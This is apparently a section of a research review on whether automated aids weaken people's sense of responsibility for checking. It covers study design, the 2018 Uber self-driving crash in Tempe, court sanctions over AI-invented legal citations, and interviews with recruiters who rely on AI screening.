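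A positive interaction would not prove diffusion, however. Someone working after the robot may feel just as responsible for finding defects but take less care because a missed one no longer looks like their own fault. Accountability would correct this too, so the error counts would be the same as under diffusion. Only the ratings of felt responsibility can distinguish the two explanations.

If people skip checks as a rational way to save effort, the effect of accountability should depend on how strong it is. In the earlier example with 1,000 boards, an inspector valued a catch at $5, so an average check behind the aid was worth 3 cents and cost 10 cents in effort. If accountability raised the value of a catch to $10, a check would be worth 6 cents, which is still less than the effort. At $20, it would be worth 12 cents, and the inspector would start checking again. Strong accountability could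 therefore reduce the ten misses to about six, as it does under diffusion, without changing how responsible the inspector feels. Testing several strengths of accountability would show whether people change their behaviour gradually or only once checking becomes worthwhile.

The task would also have to be hard enough that people make mistakes without an aid. In Skitka's flight task, students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six critical events, compared with 2.44 for students with one. If accountability halved everyone's misses, it would prevent 0.09 misses without the aid and 1.22 with it. A researcher might mistake this difference for evidence of diffusion, when it would arise because students without the aid made so few errors to begin with.

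Comparing proportions as well as numbers would help avoid that mistake. In the table, accountability under diffusion prevents 40% of the misses with the aid but only 17% of those without it, so the larger effect with the aid isn't just due to there being more misses to prevent.

Detecting the interaction would take more people than most of these experiments have had. If the number of misses has a standard deviation of four within each group of *n* people, the standard error of the interaction is √(4 × 4²/*n*), or 8/√*n*. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of three misses, the interaction must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which requires about 56 people per group, or 224 in total. With 24 per group, as in Liu and Wu's study, the chance of detecting it would be less than half.

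Researchers should ask about responsibility halfway through the session, as in the suggested change to the car-pricing experiment, and compare the answers with how many defects people miss afterward. The question might remind people that they are responsible, so researchers could leave it out for a random half of each group and see whether that half misses more defects.

Even if an aid lowered felt responsibility and accountability restored both responsibility and checking, there would be some doubt about whether feeling responsible made people check. They might check only because they fear a bad review from the supervisor who goes through their results. To exclude this, researchers could keep everyone anonymous and change only whether they describe the robot as a partner or an instrument. If people told that it was an instrument felt more responsible and found more defects, although they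 knew nobody could trace a miss to them, fear of evaluation could not explain the difference.

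## Accidents, court cases and interviews from workplaces

In most of the experiments, people worked with an automated aid for an hour or two, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Accident reports, court records and interviews cover people who had used automation for months, worked with colleagues and managers, and could lose their jobs or face prosecution. This evidence can include causes that are absent from laboratory experiments, such as a supervisor who never watches the monitoring video.

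Evidence from accidents, court cases and interviews is weaker on whether a failure happened because people felt less responsible. It seldom includes a comparison group doing the same work without the machine. Investigators also arrive after the harm, when the people involved know the outcome and have reasons to admit or deny responsibility. Their records rarely include a measure of how responsible those people felt while they could still have checked the machine's output.

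### The test-vehicle death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employee Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents but does not assign legal liability, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system sounded an alarm only about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

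Operators like Vasquez had explicit duties to watch the road and the system, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, log unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. But cabin video shows that Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

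NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports a different account from her lawyers, who said that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone and that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, part of the problem was a second work task competing for her attention.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. She could evidently respond quickly to a warning, but she failed to watch for a danger that the system did not warn her about. This is an omission error, like those the students made in Skitka's flight simulation.

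### Diffusion, boredom or weak supervision

Records of where Vasquez looked can't show how responsible she felt for the driving. A person who feels that the car is responsible might well look at a phone, but other explanations fit the same facts.

Boredom is an obvious alternative explanation. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and on the night of the crash she was on her second lap. The NTSB attributes her distraction to "automation complacency", meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. This explanation doesn't require that she felt less responsible or trusted the system completely. She had reasons to doubt the system, because it had disengaged once on that trip and, as she told investigators, she routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

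The strongest evidence is for weak supervision. Uber had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even with so few checks, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. An operator in her position could reasonably expect to use a phone without anyone noticing.

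Until autumn 2017, Uber put two operators in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both tasks to one person. The NTSB concluded that this change increased the risk, because a second operator could spot hazards and remind the driver of her duties. A colleague in the passenger seat would also have seen the phone. Diffusion of responsibility would instead predict that an operator working alone is more careful. A second person can therefore make neglect more visible as well as spread responsibility, though a single crash can't show which effect is larger.

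After the crash, Uber went back to having two operators in each car, expanded their training and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Uber made these changes together, so if operators monitored better afterwards, it would be unclear which changes had helped.

### The engineers, the managers and the prosecutors

Diffusion of responsibility may also have occurred among the people who designed and ran the tests. Uber's engineers had set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever their system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking kept the car from hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber's system also delayed hard braking for one second, partly to let the operator take over. The company had no dedicated safety manager.

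The engineers and the operator may each have seen less need for care, since the operator was there to catch what the software missed and the software could be expected to catch most hazards. But the engineers also had technical reasons for their choices. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and they meant the delay to prevent sudden braking at false alarms.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. The result somewhat resembles a moral crumple zone, although Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road.

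### Lawyers who filed invented citations

When lawyers cite cases invented by AI, courts make them explain under oath who did what, which gives a clearer view of how people share a duty to check. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court generally certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. In 1989 the Supreme Court said this responsibility is personal and cannot be delegated.

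In *Lacey v. State Farm* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), an insurance dispute, the court had appointed a retired judge as special master to settle a disagreement over documents. A senior lawyer at one firm used AI tools to write an outline, and lawyers at a second firm turned it into a ten-page brief. The special master found that about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and that at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

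In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit against a former head of Alabama's prison system, the defence filed two motions containing five false citations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order* (2025) traces them to a partner at the law firm Butler Snow, who had asked ChatGPT for supporting cases. The lawyers in the two cases gave these accounts:

| Lawyer | What they left unchecked | Their explanation | Knew about the AI? |
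|---|---|---|---|
| California, senior lawyer | Citations in the AI-assisted outline | Assumed that a full citation check had taken place before filing | Yes |
| California, associate who drafted the brief | Citations taken from the outline | Believed they were accurate and already checked | No |
| California, partner at the second firm | All the citations | Presumed that the first firm would check them before filing | No |
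| Alabama, partner | Citations from ChatGPT | Called it a serious error in judgement | Yes |
| Alabama, lawyer who signed the motions | Citations added by the partner | Did not normally check citations that supervisors added | No |
| Alabama, head of the practice group | Legal authorities in the one motion he looked at | The partner had already reviewed it | No |

Four of the six did not know that a colleague had used AI, so they can't have handed responsibility to it. Any diffusion of responsibility in their cases was among people.

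The head of the Alabama practice group came closest to describing diffusion of responsibility. He scanned the motion and replied within about 15 minutes, and later said he would have reviewed it in more detail if he had been "the sole reviewing attorney". In the double-check experiments, people who could see a reliable partner's results also put in less effort. But the practice head also gave confidence in his colleagues as a reason, and his statement about being the sole reviewer was hypothetical.

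The California associate said in his statement that he verified the cases he had found himself, but not those from the senior lawyer's outline. Both kinds of citation were in the same brief, so general carelessness doesn't explain the difference. He may have felt less responsible for a colleague's citations, or trusted them more. He said he trusted them because he had once worked at the senior lawyer's firm and thought highly of its standards.

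That kind of trust is usually justified. After the Alabama case, an outside firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 of Butler Snow's filings and found no more invented ones. The five invented citations therefore amount to about one in 480. If checking a citation takes two minutes, a lawyer would spend about 16 hours for each invented one found. That much work is probably still worthwhile to avoid what happened to the three Alabama lawyers, whom the judge publicly reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the state bar. Skipping the checks to save effort therefore made sense only if they thought the risk was much lower than one in 480, which they may well have. The head of the group said that in more than a decade he had never known the partner to add a citation without validating it.

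Only the two lawyers who used the AI could have diffused responsibility to it, and neither described it as sharing their duty to check. The Alabama partner had first used ChatGPT for questions about diet, family trips and colleges, then for background research at work. He sent back one of the drafts at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning. Growing trust, tiredness or haste could each explain why he did not look up the cases.

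The California lawyers also relied on the special master, who had emailed them about two citations that could not be found. They removed those two and refiled the brief with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. The partner at the second firm said he had been confident that the problem was most likely limited to what the special master had identified. He took the lack of further complaints as a sign that the rest was sound, much as an inspector might assume that a circuit board with no marked defects has none.

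### What a signature achieves

The lawyer who signed the Alabama motions told the court he understood that signing meant verifying their contents. But in practice, his group expected whoever added a citation to have checked it. Everyone in the office relied on the partner who added the citations, so when the partner didn't check them, nobody else did.

Butler Snow had also warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required full checks of any research done with it. Despite the policy and the signature, no one looked up the five cases. Similarly, in the experiments, telling recruiters or physicians that they were responsible had little effect. Naming a responsible person establishes whom to blame, but it doesn't ensure that the person makes time to check or even believes a check is still needed.

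These cases show that an explicit, personal duty to verify is not enough by itself. They don't show that formal responsibility is useless, because courts see only the failures. If the duty led lawyers to catch 99 of every 100 invented citations, sanctions orders would still describe only the one they missed. Butler Snow has since planned a procedure in which someone must confirm that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant before a document goes to court. Such a rule assigns a specific action, and a supervisor can check whether it has been done.

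The lawyers' apologies are poor evidence of how responsible they felt when they filed. In California, the special master ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 but declined to punish any individual, partly because their admissions had been "full, fair, and sincere". Lawyers facing sanctions have a strong reason to accept responsibility, whatever they felt beforehand. They also have a reason to mention that they thought someone else had checked.

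### Recruiters who feel in charge

Interviews can reach people before anything has gone wrong. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States for about an hour each between September and December 2025. The recruiters worked in eight industries and used tools ranging from ChatGPT to agents that screen applicants by themselves.

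Most interviewees felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions and that AI did only low-level tasks. Yet many rarely questioned or verified its output. One used an AI filter for the first screening of candidates and felt no need to double-check it because she trusted it. Another said that an AI agent approved 15% of candidates and that she could "almost blindly" send them to the next stage. She still felt in control because she was "still the responsible one".

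These recruiters described the reverse of what the diffusion proposal predicts. If their descriptions are accurate, they felt in charge but checked little, so a lost sense of responsibility is unlikely to be the reason. Trust is a more direct explanation, and several of them mentioned trust or the time that AI saved.

The study has limits as a test of diffusion. Surati and colleagues asked mainly about control rather than responsibility, and had no comparison group of recruiters working without AI. They contacted 560 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, and those who agreed may have been unusually confident about their use of AI. Recruiters may also have wanted to sound responsible to a researcher. Because nobody assessed the AI's recommendations, it isn't clear how often skipping a check led to a worse decision.

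The interviews also show how unchecked output can pass from one person to the next. One recruiter had an AI summarise candidates' answers and put the summaries in the file for the hiring manager. A full transcript was available, but people very rarely opened it. A manager reading such a summary may assume the recruiter has checked it, as the California lawyers assumed about the outline. In some companies, AI also wrote the job description, the interview questions and the scoring guide, so the manager had little independent information to check the summary against.

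The recruiter who called herself the responsible one said this was because the agent would do only what she told it to do. She seems to have understood her responsibility as giving the right instructions rather than checking the results. Someone who sees the job this way could give the top rating when asked how responsible they feel and still never open a rejected application.
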